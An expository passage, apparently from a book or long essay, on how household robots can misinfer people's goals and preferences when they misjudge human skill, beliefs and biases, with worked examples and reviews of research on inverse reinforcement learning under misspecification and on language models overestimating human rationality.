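A robot without the curse of knowledge can still misjudge people if it assumes that they don't have it either. When Yongsatianchot asked GPT-5 how people would answer the violin task, it predicted that they would give the original container 80 to 85 per cent. Birch and Bloom's participants gave it between 59 and 71 per cent, depending on what they knew.

In the violin task, the people predicting Vicki's behaviour are the ones with the bias. Vicki doesn't know that her sister moved the violin, so that knowledge can't affect where she looks. In some of its reasoning traces, GPT-5 attributed the participants' errors to Vicki, reasoning that she might confuse a container with its position. But she is fictional, and the 59 per cent is an average of people's guesses about her, so it doesn't measure how often a real person in her situation would look in the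 blue container.

A household robot should therefore set w to zero when predicting where the woman will look for cookies that her husband moved without her knowledge. It may need a higher w when predicting what she thinks someone else knows. Suppose she has since found the cookies in box B. Her son comes in looking for them and goes to box A, and she says nothing. The robot has to infer whether she would like him to have the cookies or doesn't mind either way, and it starts with equal priors.

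If she wanted him to have the cookies and realised that he didn't know about the swap, she would tell him with probability 0.9. If she didn't mind, she would say nothing with probability 0.9. When she says nothing, a robot that assumes she has no bias gives a probability of 0.10 that she wants him to have the cookies. Suppose instead there is a 14 per cent chance that she wrongly assumes he knows, and that she always stays silent if she does. The likelihood of silence if she wants him to have the cookies then rises from 0.1 to 0.86 × 0.1 + 0.14, or 0.226, and the probability that she wants him to have them rises to 0.20.

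The 14 per cent comes from Birch and Bloom's results. The later replications suggest 6 per cent, which gives a probability of 0.15. Neither correction changes which explanation is more likely, and both come from a laboratory puzzle, so a designer shouldn't treat them as constants of human behaviour. The correction would matter more if people often overlooked what others don't know, as they might when they are busy or giving instructions about something very familiar. A robot can allow for this by asking before it treats someone's silence, or a missing step in their instructions, as deliberate.

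## Allowing for different skill

A robot can know exactly what a woman is able to reach, see and remember, and still misinterpret her actions because it expects her to do everything as well as it does. Suppose she uses a joystick to steer a robot arm towards a mug on the left or a glass on the right. To help her, the robot has to infer which one she wants. She pushes left three times and right twice. Unlike the joystick users who could not carry a cup upright, she can make every movement the task requires. She may have pushed both ways because her hand slipped, because she misunderstands what the joystick does, or because she wants something that is not on the robot's list of goals.

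### Random slips

The robot's own movements go the wrong way 2 per cent of the time. If it assumes that she slips equally rarely, each push to the left multiplies the odds that she wants the mug by 0.98/0.02, or 49, and each push to the right divides them by 49. Two pushes in each direction cancel out, and the remaining push to the left makes the robot 98 per cent sure that she wants the mug, starting from equal priors. But she slips 30 per cent of the time, so the ratio should be 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33, and the robot should be only 70 per cent sure.

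Assuming the wrong slip rate affects how soon the robot acts but not which goal it favours, because at any rate below 50 per cent it favours the side with more pushes. If she wants the mug, there is a 16 per cent chance that at least three of her first five pushes go the wrong way. A robot that assumes a 2 per cent slip rate would then be at least 98 per cent sure that she wants the glass, and would probably start moving towards it. With the correct rate, it would usually be 70 per cent sure and could wait. After 15 pushes, the chance that it favours the wrong goal falls to 5 per cent.

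The robot can also learn the slip rate without knowing her goal. Suppose it starts by treating slip rates of 2 and 30 per cent as equally likely. Someone who slips 2 per cent of the time will rarely produce a three-to-two split, so these five pushes raise the probability of the 30 per cent rate to 0.99. The robot then reaches the correct probability that she wants the mug, 0.70.

In a choice between two options, the slip rate restates the rationality parameter β. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023), which presents a system for inferring goals from written descriptions, notes that the Boltzmann formula can account for non-systematic departures from the best action but not for other forms of approximate rationality.

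### Wrong beliefs about the controls

Suppose the woman thinks the joystick is inverted, and so pushes left to move the arm right. If she still slips 30 per cent of the time, the same five pushes make it 70 per cent likely that she wants the glass. The robot favours the mug whatever slip rate below 50 per cent it assumes. A rate above 50 per cent would give the right answer, but only because assuming that she usually pushes the wrong way is equivalent to assuming that she thinks the joystick is inverted. Watching for longer makes the error worse, because she keeps pushing left most of the time and the robot assigns the mug an ever higher probability.

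Teachers of programming often see errors of this kind. *Can LLMs Simulate Novice Programmers' Misconceptions?* (Bauer, 2026) describes a long-standing view in computer science education that novices' mistakes come from specific misconceptions rather than chance. One of its quiz questions shows a program that checks whether a list has anything in it *and* whether its first item is 1. The list is empty, so Python stops after the first check and the program runs without an error. A student who thinks Python always does both checks will expect an error, and will probably expect one in every similar program.

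The robot could allow for a 20 per cent chance that the woman has the joystick backwards. Given her five pushes, the probability that she wants the mug would then be 62 per cent. It could never rise above 80 per cent, however many more times she pushed left, because she would push the same way if she wanted the glass and had the joystick backwards as she would if she wanted the mug and understood the joystick. To tell these apart, the robot has to watch her when it already knows what she wants. Suppose it asks her to move the arm left, and eight of her next ten pushes are to the right. The probability that she has the joystick backwards rises from 20 to 98 per cent, and the robot can now infer from the original five pushes that she wants the glass with a probability of 69 per cent.

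Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, developed a general method based on this idea. It estimates a person's internal dynamics model, which is the person's own belief about what their actions will do. Reddy and colleagues assume that people choose well given that belief, even if the result looks bad in the real world. In their model, someone in state s picks an action a by the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, where

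Q(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)], with s′ distributed as T(s′ | s, a)

V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a))

R is the reward, s′ is the next state, and E is the average over the next states the person expects. V is the value of being in a state, and γ sets how much future rewards count. T is the internal dynamics model. Ordinary IRL assumes that T matches the real physics and looks for R. Reddy and colleagues start from tasks in which they know R, and look for T:

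1. The person attempts several tasks with known goals, and the algorithm records each state and the action they took in it.
2. The algorithm gives each task its own Q, since the rewards differ, but uses one T for all of them.
3. It adjusts Q and T together to minimise Σ −log π(a | s) + (ρ/2) Σ δ(s, a)². The first term is smaller when the model makes the person's actions more probable. δ is the gap between the two sides of the equation for Q, and ρ sets how heavily the algorithm penalises that gap.
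4. It then keeps T fixed and uses it to interpret the person's actions in tasks with unknown goals.

The algorithm can record what the arm did, but it has to infer what the person expected the arm to do. It needs several tasks because, with only one, everything the person does could be explained by a belief that every action leads straight to the target. Reddy and colleagues sometimes also assume that the person expects each action to do what one of the available actions really does. This suits the inverted joystick, where the woman expects a push to the left to do what a push to the right does.

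They first tested the method on simulated people. One used arrow keys to move a point around a square. The keys controlled the point's acceleration, but this person acted as though they set its velocity and the point had no inertia, so the point kept overshooting the target or leaving the square. The algorithm recovered both false beliefs from the person's behaviour on 49 tasks. In another simulation, a person on a grid had the direction keys mixed up. Standard IRL could not learn this person's rewards when it assumed they knew what the keys did, but it learned them accurately when it used the estimated internal dynamics. Estimating the rewards and the dynamics at the same time worked better than chance but much worse than estimating the dynamics first.

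Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. There were nine possible landing sites, each a separate task with a known goal. Each person played 45 rounds with the assistant's help and 45 without, in varying order. The algorithm found that their unassisted flying would have made more sense in a slower version of the game, where the forces were weaker. When a player pressed a key, the assistant calculated what that key would have done in the slower game and fired whichever thruster would come closest to that result in the real one.

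With this help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less often (p < 0.0001 for both). On a seven-point scale, agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25. Agreement with "My actions were carried out" rose from 4.83 to 5.50, which was not statistically significant. Players also took 84 actions a minute, up from 18.

The study shows that the estimated model is useful, but it is weaker evidence that the model captures what people believed. The assistance reduced the spacecraft's average speed by 30 per cent, which would also have helped players who understood the physics perfectly but couldn't react fast enough. This matters little if the aim is to help someone land, but more if a robot later uses the model in a task where the person has plenty of time, because the robot would then be correcting for a false belief that the person may not have.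 The study with people tested only whether the assistant could infer the next state a player wanted, and only the simulations tested whether the method could recover an unknown reward.

Each player's own flights led to the same model as the pooled flights of earlier players. If other controls also confuse most beginners in the same way, a designer could correct for the confusion without testing every user. But the method assumes that a person's beliefs stay the same, which is unlikely while the person is still learning.

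Gopinath, Nejati Javaremi and Argall (2020), in *Customized Handling of Unintended Interface Operation in Assistive Robots*, measured slips and misunderstandings separately. Their participants used a sip-and-puff device, which people with severe motor impairments can operate by breathing through a straw. Hard and soft sips and puffs either move the robot or change the direction in which it can move. In one test, participants saw a movement and chose the breath that would produce it, which measured how well they understood the controls. In the other, they saw the name of a breath, such as "soft puff", and tried to produce it, which measured slips. The two sets of results combine as follows:

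P(measured breath | intended movement) = Σ P(measured breath | intended breath) × P(intended breath | intended movement)

The sum runs over the four breaths. Ten people then steered a simulated robot along set paths. When the system was confident that a breath was a mistake, it either blocked the breath or replaced it with the one it inferred the person had meant. Replacing mistakes made people faster and more successful. Blocking them prevented unnecessary changes of direction but made people slower than with no help. The system was given the path each person was supposed to follow, so it had to infer only their intended commands, not their goal.

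This formula treats each command as a separate chance to get the controls wrong, so a designer who adapts it to goal inference needs to be careful with lasting misunderstandings. Suppose the woman with the joystick slips 30 per cent of the time and has made ten more pushes to the left than to the right. If she also has a separate 20 per cent chance of confusing the directions on each push, the mug is 99 per cent likely to be her goal. If there is instead a 20 per cent chance that she has had the joystick backwards all along, the mug is only 80 per cent likely.

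### Plans that fail

A person can understand the controls and still plan badly. Suppose the woman carries a tray in both hands up to a closed fridge. She either wants to put it in the fridge or is on her way to the counter beside it. The robot would open the fridge before picking up a tray to put inside, so it would approach as she did with probability 0.02 if it wanted to use the fridge and 0.10 if it was heading for the counter. With equal priors, it gives the fridge a probability of 0.17. But about half the time she plans only one step ahead, and then she would walk up to the closed fridge with probability 0.9 if she wanted to use it. Allowing for this raises the likelihood of her action under the fridge goal from 0.02 to 0.46, and the probability that she wants the fridge to 0.82.

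Even toddlers can make this kind of inference. MIT CSAIL's *Building machines that better understand human goals* describes an experiment by Warneken and Tomasello in which an 18-month-old watched a man with an armful of books bump them against a closed cabinet. The toddler then opened the doors for him.

The program of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues models people as planning a short way ahead, acting and then planning again. In this model, the amount of planning varies at random, with medium amounts the most common, and the person sometimes explores a poor route. The program itself works in a similar way. It keeps a set of hypotheses, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan, drops those that stop matching what the person does, and extends the remaining plans only when they run out of steps.

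In one example, an agent in a maze wants a blue gem behind locked doors, and each key opens only one door. The agent should collect two other keys before using its first, but it uses the first key to get closer to the gem and can then no longer reach it. An observer who assumed good planning would take this as evidence that the agent didn't want the blue gem. The program identifies the blue gem as the goal when the agent unlocks the door.

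Zhi-Xuan and colleagues asked eight people to judge an agent's goal at regular intervals in ten such mazes. In six of these, the agent took a poor route or failed. The program's probabilities correlated at 0.89 with the people's average judgements, compared with 0.51 for IRL using the Boltzmann formula. In one maze, the agent picked up a key and then turned back for another. The people's judgements and the program's probabilities both shifted to a different goal, but IRL's top guess stayed the same because it treated the return trip as noise.

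This was a pilot study with only eight people, and the program was not more accurate at every stage. IRL often failed to finish its calculations in the larger tasks, so Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tested a version that was given the agent's whole route in advance. A quarter of the way through the maze, the program ranked the right gem first in 74 per cent of cases, and this version of IRL did so in 44 per cent. Three-quarters of the way through, the program was still at 74 per cent, but the IRL version had reached 80 per cent. Modelling limited planning therefore helped most at the beginning, when a robot has the best chance of preventing a mistake.

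A robot that plans by searching could adjust its self-model for the woman's skill by running its planner on her situation with a lower limit on how far ahead it searches. It would still need to find out how far ahead she usually plans.

### Goals missing from the robot's list

In self-as-simulator reasoning, a robot can only attribute goals that it has a policy for. Suppose the woman takes a carton of milk from the fridge, sniffs it and puts it back. She is checking whether it has gone off, but the robot doesn't drink milk and has no such goal. It can pour milk, rearrange the fridge or wipe the shelf, and the likelihoods of her behaviour under these goals are 0.010, 0.002 and 0.001. With equal priors, the robot divides each likelihood by their total, 0.013, and becomes 77 per cent sure that she wants to pour milk. It fetches her a glass, although none of its goals explains what she did.

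The low likelihoods alone don't reveal the problem, because any long sequence of actions has a low likelihood, even under the right goal. For example, someone who pushes a joystick left or right at random has about a one in a million chance of producing any particular sequence of 20 pushes.

One remedy is to add "something else" to the list of goals. Suppose it has a prior of 0.1, each of the other goals has a prior of 0.3, and "something else" gives equal probability to 32 things she might do with the carton. The probability that she wants to pour milk falls to 0.43, and the probability of "something else" is 0.44. With 1,000 things instead of 32, the probability of "something else" is only 0.025, and pouring milk is back up to 0.75. The designer has to choose how many things to include, and there is no obviously correct way to count what a person might do with a carton of milk.

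"Something else" can prompt the robot to ask a question, but the robot can't use it to work out how to help. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that their program uses a fixed list of goals, whereas people can have an unlimited number. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) presents a method that proposes new goals as it observes a person's actions. In a game where someone spells words with lettered blocks, seeing an "i" on top of an "n" leads it to propose "pink". It then tests each proposal by simulating how a person with limited planning would pursue it.

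This removes the need for a complete list, but the robot must still be able to simulate each goal it proposes. In the word game this is easy, because every word involves stacking blocks. For the milk, the robot would need a model of how people check whether food has gone off, which it cannot get from its own behaviour.

A robot can also consider the right goal but know only one way to achieve it. If it always opens a stuck jar by gripping harder, it might think a woman tapping a jar's lid on the counter is trying to make a noise.

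### Whether language models overrate people

The evidence so far suggests that language models often overestimate people's competence, although a designer might hope that a language model would predict slips, misunderstandings and bad planning better than a robot's controller does.

In the spring of 2024, Liu, Geng and colleagues asked language models to predict which of two gambles a person would choose, such as a certain $5 or a 50 per cent chance of $10 (*Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*, 2025). They compared the predictions with people's real choices in nearly 10,000 problems. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with always picking the gamble with the higher average payout, compared with only 0.48 for people's choices. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose, its answers were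 closer to people's real choices.

In a task closer to goal inference, they also gave the models 47 choices between sets of sweets and asked how strongly each choice suggested that the person liked a particular sweet. GPT-4o's ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with people's, because people also tend to assume that others choose rationally. A designer who checks whether a robot's inferences look sensible could therefore make the same assumption and miss the problem. For the same reason, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' correlation of 0.89 shows that their program judges goals much as people do, but not that it judges them correctly.

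These models are now old. In a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found that more advanced models gave more human-like answers in tasks about preferences, while large advanced models often gave rational answers in tasks about beliefs. However, they tested the models' own decisions, not their predictions about people. More recent evidence about how models judge people comes mostly from education.

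Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, asked 21 models to estimate the difficulty of exam questions that real students had already taken. The models saw the correct answers, but their estimates had an average rank correlation of only 0.28 with the real difficulty. GPT-5 reached 0.34, below the older GPT-4.1 at 0.44. The stronger models tended to rate questions as too easy. For 70 per cent of the questions in the hardest third for students on a medical licensing exam, at least nine in ten models could give the correct answer.

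Telling a model to answer as a weak student made almost no difference. GPT-5's score on SAT mathematics fell from 92.4 to 91.4 per cent. Li and colleagues kept these instructions short and gave no examples of students' mistakes, so a more detailed prompt might do better. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) argues that the problem is more basic, because a model cannot unlearn expert methods, which still shape its reasoning when it plays a novice.

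Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska studied longer conversations, in which teachers practised on simulated pupils, in *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (2026). Each pupil was supposed to keep certain gaps and misconceptions. In two of the three lessons, the pupil showed knowledge or used methods it was not supposed to have in more than half of the violations. Xu and colleagues chose transcripts that contained violations, so these figures don't show how common violations are.

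They then asked five model configurations some of the same teachers' questions. In the subtraction lesson, GPT-5.3-chat broke character in 62 per cent of runs when given only the question, and in 70 to 90 per cent when also given the conversation. More capable models generally did better, but GPT-5.5 did slightly worse in conversations with high reasoning effort than with none. A designer therefore can't assume that more reasoning will make a model better at predicting a beginner.

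In *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026), models consistently overestimated how often learners would get each step of a problem right, even after further prompting. *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026) tested seven models with between 4 and 120 billion parameters and found that they dropped an assigned misconception at any hint of correction and worked out the answer from their own knowledge. A robot that used such a model might tell the woman once that her joystick is not inverted, and then mistakenly assume she has stopped pushing it the wrong way.

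The kind of mistake matters as well as the number. *StudentSim* (2026), which proposes training models specifically to simulate students, cites earlier work in which simulated students differed from real ones in how many problems they solved and which errors they made. If a model predicts too few random slips, a designer could raise its slip rate. If it predicts the wrong misconceptions, raising the rate would not help, and the designer would have to watch people attempt tasks with known goals.

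## What goes wrong when inverse reinforcement learning assumes the wrong rationality

Many of the errors described so far came from a robot treating a person as a copy of itself. A robot that uses IRL can avoid this, because its rule for how people choose doesn't have to resemble its own controller. But the rule can still be wrong, and the robot will then infer preferences that people don't have.

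### The wrong β

Suppose the woman in the kitchen prefers tea to coffee by 1 unit of reward and chooses by the Boltzmann formula with β = 2. She picks tea with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻²), or 0.88. A robot that assumes β = 2/3 infers from this probability that the difference in reward is 3 units, because 2/3 × 3 is also 2. The probabilities of her choices depend only on the product of β and the difference in reward, so the robot's model fits them perfectly and watching her for longer won't expose the mistake.

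This error is often harmless. If she chooses among ten drinks with the same β, the robot triples every difference and still ranks the drinks correctly. The error matters when the robot compares her preference with something it did not learn from her choices. Suppose the tea has run out and the designer has set the penalty for keeping her waiting at 2 units. The robot goes to the shop because it expects tea to be worth 3 extra units to her, for a net gain of 1. Tea is actually worth 1 extra unit, so she ends up 1 unit worse off.

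The robot can also go wrong if she chooses more carefully at some times than at others. Suppose she picks her afternoon drink with β = 2, but picks her breakfast half asleep, with β = 0.5. She prefers tea to coffee by 1 unit and toast to cereal by 2, so she takes tea 88 per cent of the time and toast 73 per cent. A robot that assumes β = 1 for both choices infers a difference of 2 for tea and 1 for toast. It will correctly serve her tea and toast when it has both. But if it can carry only one of them home from the shop, it will bring the tea, even though she would rather have the bread.

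### Errors that always go the same way

A robot with the wrong β still infers correctly which of two options she prefers, but a systematic bias in her choices can reverse that inference. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) studies people who have false beliefs or who make plans and then abandon them. It models the second kind with hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d steps away counts for only 1 / (1 + kd) of its value. With k = 1 and steps of a day, someone would take $100 now over $110 tomorrow. They would also prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30, but by the thirtieth day they would switch to the $100.

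The same thing can happen with snacks. Suppose cookies are worth 6 to the woman when she eats them and −4 an hour later, while an apple is worth 1 and then 3. The totals are 2 for the cookies and 4 for the apple. Three hours beforehand, with k = 1 and time measured in hours, she values the cookies at 6/4 − 4/5 = 0.70 and the apple at 1/4 + 3/5 = 0.85, so she plans to have the apple. At the counter, she values the cookies at 6 − 4/2 = 4 and the apple at 1 + 3/2 = 2.5. With β = 1, she takes the cookies 82 per cent of the time.

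A robot that assumes Boltzmann rationality with the same β = 1, but without this kind of discounting, infers that she prefers the cookies by 1.5 units. Judged by the totals, she prefers the apple by 2 units. Changing β doesn't help, because with any positive β the robot concludes that she prefers whichever option she chooses more often. More observations only make it more confident in the wrong conclusion, as with the tall robot and the row of boxes.

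Evans and colleagues' program jointly infers what someone values, what they believe, how noisily they choose, how steeply they discount future rewards, and whether they foresee their own changes of mind. In one example, Alice takes the shortest route towards a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop that she passes on the way. The program infers that either her choices are very noisy or she did not foresee the temptation. If she did not foresee it, she must value the café more than the doughnuts, or she would not have set out for it, but not by enough to resist them when she was nearby. Beth takes a longer route that bypasses the doughnut shop, perhaps to avoid temptation, or perhaps because she was heading for a noodle shop and did not know it had closed.

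When someone chose doughnuts in two episodes out of three, the program gave a probability of 0.59 that they preferred the café. A version that did not model time inconsistency inferred that they preferred doughnuts and treated the café visit as noise. The 0.59 indicates little confidence, and it depends on the priors. It rises if the prior probability of very noisy choices is lower.

Evans and colleagues compared the program's explanations with people's. In their first experiment, 120 people gave their highest ratings to explanations that involved giving in to temptation or avoiding it. The participants had already seen evidence that the character liked the café, which made those explanations easier to reach. The comparison also measures agreement rather than accuracy, since nobody knows what an invented character wants.

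### Why behaviour cannot settle the question

We can say that the woman really prefers the apple only if we decide that the totals count and momentary temptation does not. Her behaviour doesn't settle this, because she could also value immediate pleasure above all and make foolish plans three hours ahead.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turn this into a general argument. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is the reward function and p is the planner, which turns any reward function into a policy and so contains all the person's rationality and biases. A pair is compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π. They prove that every reward function is compatible with every policy, since one can always choose a planner that outputs π whatever the reward. Even if a robot could predict everything the woman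 will ever do, it could not use those predictions alone to rule out any account of what she wants.

Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever policy the robot adopts, its regret under some reward function is at least half the worst regret possible in that environment.

The obvious reply is that some of these accounts are absurdly contrived, and that the robot should prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair. Three absurd accounts turn out to be very simple:

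- The woman wants nothing, and her planner just outputs what she does.
- She is perfectly rational, and her only reward comes from doing exactly what she does at each moment.
- She is perfectly anti-rational. She hates doing exactly what she does, and always picks the worst option.

A short program can turn any compatible pair into the policy by applying the planner to the reward, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. A short program can also turn the policy into any of the three absurd pairs, so they are about as simple as a compatible pair can be. A sensible pair, with her actual tastes and biases, is likely to be more complex. And for any sensible pair there is another of nearly the same complexity in which she wants the opposite and plans in the opposite way.

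Armstrong and Mindermann call part of this argument semi-formal, because the length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible account is short. They argue that no reasonable language would have this property. The robot therefore needs what they call normative assumptions, assumptions about the reward or the planner that it cannot learn from observation. People seem to share many of these, since they often agree about when someone is being irrational.

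Learning someone's internal dynamics model from tasks with known goals relies on such an assumption, namely that the person is trying to do each task. Most IRL methods make a stronger assumption by fixing the planner in advance.

### How wrong the fixed planner can be

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors in the planner a robot can tolerate. They suppose that a robot with unlimited data finds a reward function whose predicted behaviour exactly matches the person's, and ask whether it agrees with the true reward function by two standards. The weaker standard requires both functions to have the same best policies, while the stronger one requires them to rank all policies the same way.

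They apply these standards to three common models. Two are familiar: optimality, in which people always choose the best action, and Boltzmann rationality. The third is maximum causal entropy, in which people maximise their reward plus a bonus, weighted by α, for acting unpredictably.

| Assumed model | Errors that preserve the best policies | Errors that preserve the full ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | None | None; it can fail even when the model is right |
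| Boltzmann rationality | Any, if the person might take every action and takes the best ones most often | A wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | A wrong α |

The breakfast example meets only one of the two standards. The woman's β varied, but she still took the best option most often, so the robot learned to serve tea and toast. It made a mistake only when it had to rank two second-best outcomes. The cookie example meets neither standard, because the option she takes most often is the worse one.

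The result for optimality is a good reason not to assume it, though Skalse and Abate point out that most people would have guessed this. Their result about the environment surprised them more. A robot doing IRL also has to assume a transition function, which gives the probability of each outcome of an action, and a discount rate, which sets how much less a reward counts with each step of delay. If either of these differs from the one behind the person's behaviour, none of the three models is guaranteed to preserve even the best policies. The only exception for the discount rate is an environment where actions don't affect what happens next.

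This standard is strict, since a reward function fails whether it gets one best action wrong or everything wrong. Skalse and Abate presumed that a nearly correct discount rate would give a nearly correct ranking.

### How large the errors can get

Even a small error in the robot's assumptions can make the reward it infers badly wrong. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where they rank all policies the same way, to 1, where they rank them in opposite ways. They prove that if the robot's discount rate or transition function is wrong by any amount, the distance between the inferred reward and the true one cannot be guaranteed to be below 0.5. Almost all pairs of reward functions lie close to 0.5, so in the worst case the inferred reward may be no closer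 to the truth than one picked at random.

An example with a discount factor, the number that multiplies a reward for each step of delay, shows how this can happen. The woman can walk straight to the table or go by way of the cupboard. Going straight is worth 1 to her and the detour is worth 0. Her discount factor is 0.90, but the robot assumes 0.89. One reward function that fits her behaviour gives 1 for going straight, −178 for walking to the cupboard, and 200 for walking from there to the table. With the robot's discount factor, the detour is worth −178 + 0.89 × 200 = 0, which matches its true value. If the designer then corrects the discount factor but keeps the learned reward function, the detour is worth −178 + 0.90 × 200 = 2, and the robot concludes that she would rather go by the cupboard.

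Skalse and Abate's example for the transition function is a person moving around a grid on a slippery floor. Trying to go right moves the person right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, with equal probability, and the other directions work the same way. One reward function might give 1 for any step with a rightward part, while another gives −1 for a step straight right and 2 for either rightward diagonal. Both give the opposite amounts for steps to the left and nothing for steps straight up or down. On the slippery floor, trying to go right earns an average of 1 under either function, so the person behaves the same way. On a dry floor, going right earns 1 under the first function and −1 under the second.

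Skalse and Abate also consider a person whose behaviour differs slightly from the robot's model for any reason. If β is 1, someone who prefers tea by 0.01 units chooses it 50.25 per cent of the time, and someone who prefers coffee by 0.01 chooses tea 49.75 per cent of the time, so opposite preferences change behaviour by only half a percentage point. Ruling out reward functions with very small numbers does not solve this, because large amounts can cancel out, as in the cupboard example, and leave almost no difference between the options. Skalse and Abate prove that no model in which behaviour changes smoothly with reward is safe from small deviations, provided the robot considers every reward function of some fixed size.

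These are worst-case results, so a single bad pair of reward functions can break a guarantee. In the cupboard example, the robot could get a preference of 1 unit wrong only by considering a reward function with a penalty of 178 and a bonus of 200. Few designers would include such a reward function among the candidates. Skalse and Abate say that restricting the candidates might avoid some of the problems, as long as the true reward function remains a candidate.

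### Small biases and the conditions for safety

Hong and colleagues also start with a negative result, which applies to tasks with a continuous range of actions, such as how far to turn a dial. They prove that for any set of observations and any assumed model, there could be a person who differs from the model by an arbitrarily small amount and for whom those observations are the most likely ones, but whose reward the robot gets badly wrong. The squared error in the reward parameters is more than half of the largest possible.

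Suppose a number θ between 0 and 1 describes which settings of a dial someone likes. They prefer low settings when θ is near 0 and high settings when it is near 1. The robot sees them choose one setting, at the very top, and infers that θ is close to 1. But when θ is close to 0, and only then, this person hugely overvalues a tiny region around that setting. The region is so small that the bias barely affects their behaviour overall, yet it can lead the robot to infer nearly the opposite of what they like. Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely, which seems right.

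They then show that the error stays bounded under two conditions. One is that only one reward function best explains the data. The other is strong log-concavity, which roughly means that as a reward parameter rises, an action that has lost its appeal cannot regain it. The bound is:

average squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2 / c) × average divergence between the person's policy and the model

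The constant c measures how strongly the second condition holds. The divergence is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, averaged over the situations the person gets into. The left-hand side is a squared error, so the designer has to cut the divergence to a quarter to halve the limit on the error itself.

Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence that a wrong discount rate or a wrong belief about the environment can cause. The bounds shrink in proportion to the error, but they can be too loose to be useful. With five actions, a largest reward of 3 and a discount factor of 0.98, a total error of 0.01 in the probabilities of the next state gives a bound of 750, far above the divergence of 0.18 that was enough to make the correct hypothesis lose in the row of boxes.

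In experiments with three small gridworlds, a simulated person either headed past patches of lava to a distant goal or stopped at a nearer point with a lower reward. The robot had to infer how much the goal was worth. Some of the simulated people underestimated how often they would slip, and others cared too little about the future. In each case, the error in the inferred reward grew more slowly than in proportion to the divergence between the robot's model of the person and the person's actual behavior. The same pattern appeared in Lunar Lander when the simulated pilot misjudged the thrusters or had not finished learning to fly.

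Hong and colleagues also collected flights from ten people, who tended not to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. They trained a program to imitate the pooled flights, then gradually shifted the robot's assumed model of the pilot from near-perfect flying towards this imitation. As they did so, the robot inferred the landing pad's position steadily more accurately. The test was favourable because each change moved the model straight towards the policy it had to match. A designer who corrects one bias but overlooks another has no guarantee that the robot's inferences will improve.

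### Why the two sets of results do not conflict

The two groups measure error differently. If the robot infers that the woman prefers tea by 3 units instead of 1, Hong and colleagues record a squared error of 4, while Skalse and Abate record no error because the ranking is the same. If she prefers coffee by 0.01 and the robot infers that she prefers tea by 0.01, Hong and colleagues record an error of 0.0004, while Skalse and Abate record the largest error possible. If the robot only has to choose between tea and coffee, she loses only 0.01 units per drink from this second mistake, so Hong and colleagues' figure is closer to what she would care about.

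The studies also differ in which candidate rewards the robot can consider. In the experiments that came out well, the robot had to infer one number, such as the value of a goal or the position of a landing pad. Skalse and Abate's worst cases need reward functions that can add or subtract any amount at any step. A robot with a short list of goals is closer to the experiments, while one that uses a neural network to learn a reward for every step is closer to the worst cases.

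The conditions of Hong and colleagues can fail even with a single parameter. They describe a three-by-three grid in which going up is the best move when the parameter is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not between 4 and 6. Skalse and Abate object that a unique best reward function is rare in practice and that nobody has shown how often strong log-concavity holds. Both objections seem fair, but they weaken the proof more than they weaken the experiments.

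This reassurance does not apply to large errors in the model. If the woman prefers the apple by 2 units, the Boltzmann formula with β = 1 predicts she will take the cookies 12 per cent of the time, but she actually takes them 82 per cent of the time. The divergence is about 1.3. The upper limit grows with the divergence, so it guarantees little at that size. People who misunderstand the controls, or who lack options that the robot thinks they have, can produce gaps this large.

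### A better fit and a worse robot

The flights suggest that moving a model closer to how people behave improves the inferences, but *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) reports a case where it did not. The paper compares two assumptions about someone who demonstrates a task. The person may be literal and just do the task well, or pedagogic and choose demonstrations that will teach the robot what matters.

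Suppose a robot is trying to infer whether it may walk on the grass, and it sees a woman take the pavement. If the grass is off limits, she will always take the pavement. If the grass is allowed, she takes either route with equal probability if she is literal, but walks on the grass to show that it is allowed if she is pedagogic. Starting from equal priors, a robot that assumes she is literal assigns a probability of 1/3 to the grass being allowed, while one that assumes she is pedagogic assigns 0. If she is in fact literal and the grass is allowed, the second robot will be certain of the wrong answer half the time.

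Milli and Dragan prove that this asymmetry is general. When the person and robot have the same payoff, a literal robot with a pedagogic person always does at least as well as a pedagogic robot with a literal person. This is because, if both start out literal, the person can only improve the result by starting to teach, while the robot can only worsen it by ceasing to be literal.

The test used data from 60 people who moved around grids with tiles in three colours. Each colour was either safe or cost 2 points, which gave eight possible reward functions. Some participants played only for themselves (literal), and others knew that a learner would see their moves (pedagogic). As the proof predicts, the pedagogic robot with literal people did worse than the literal robot with pedagogic people. But the pedagogic robot also did slightly worse than the literal robot with pedagogic people, even though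 its model predicted their moves better. The second difference was not statistically significant, so the safer conclusion is that the better-fitting model brought no visible benefit.

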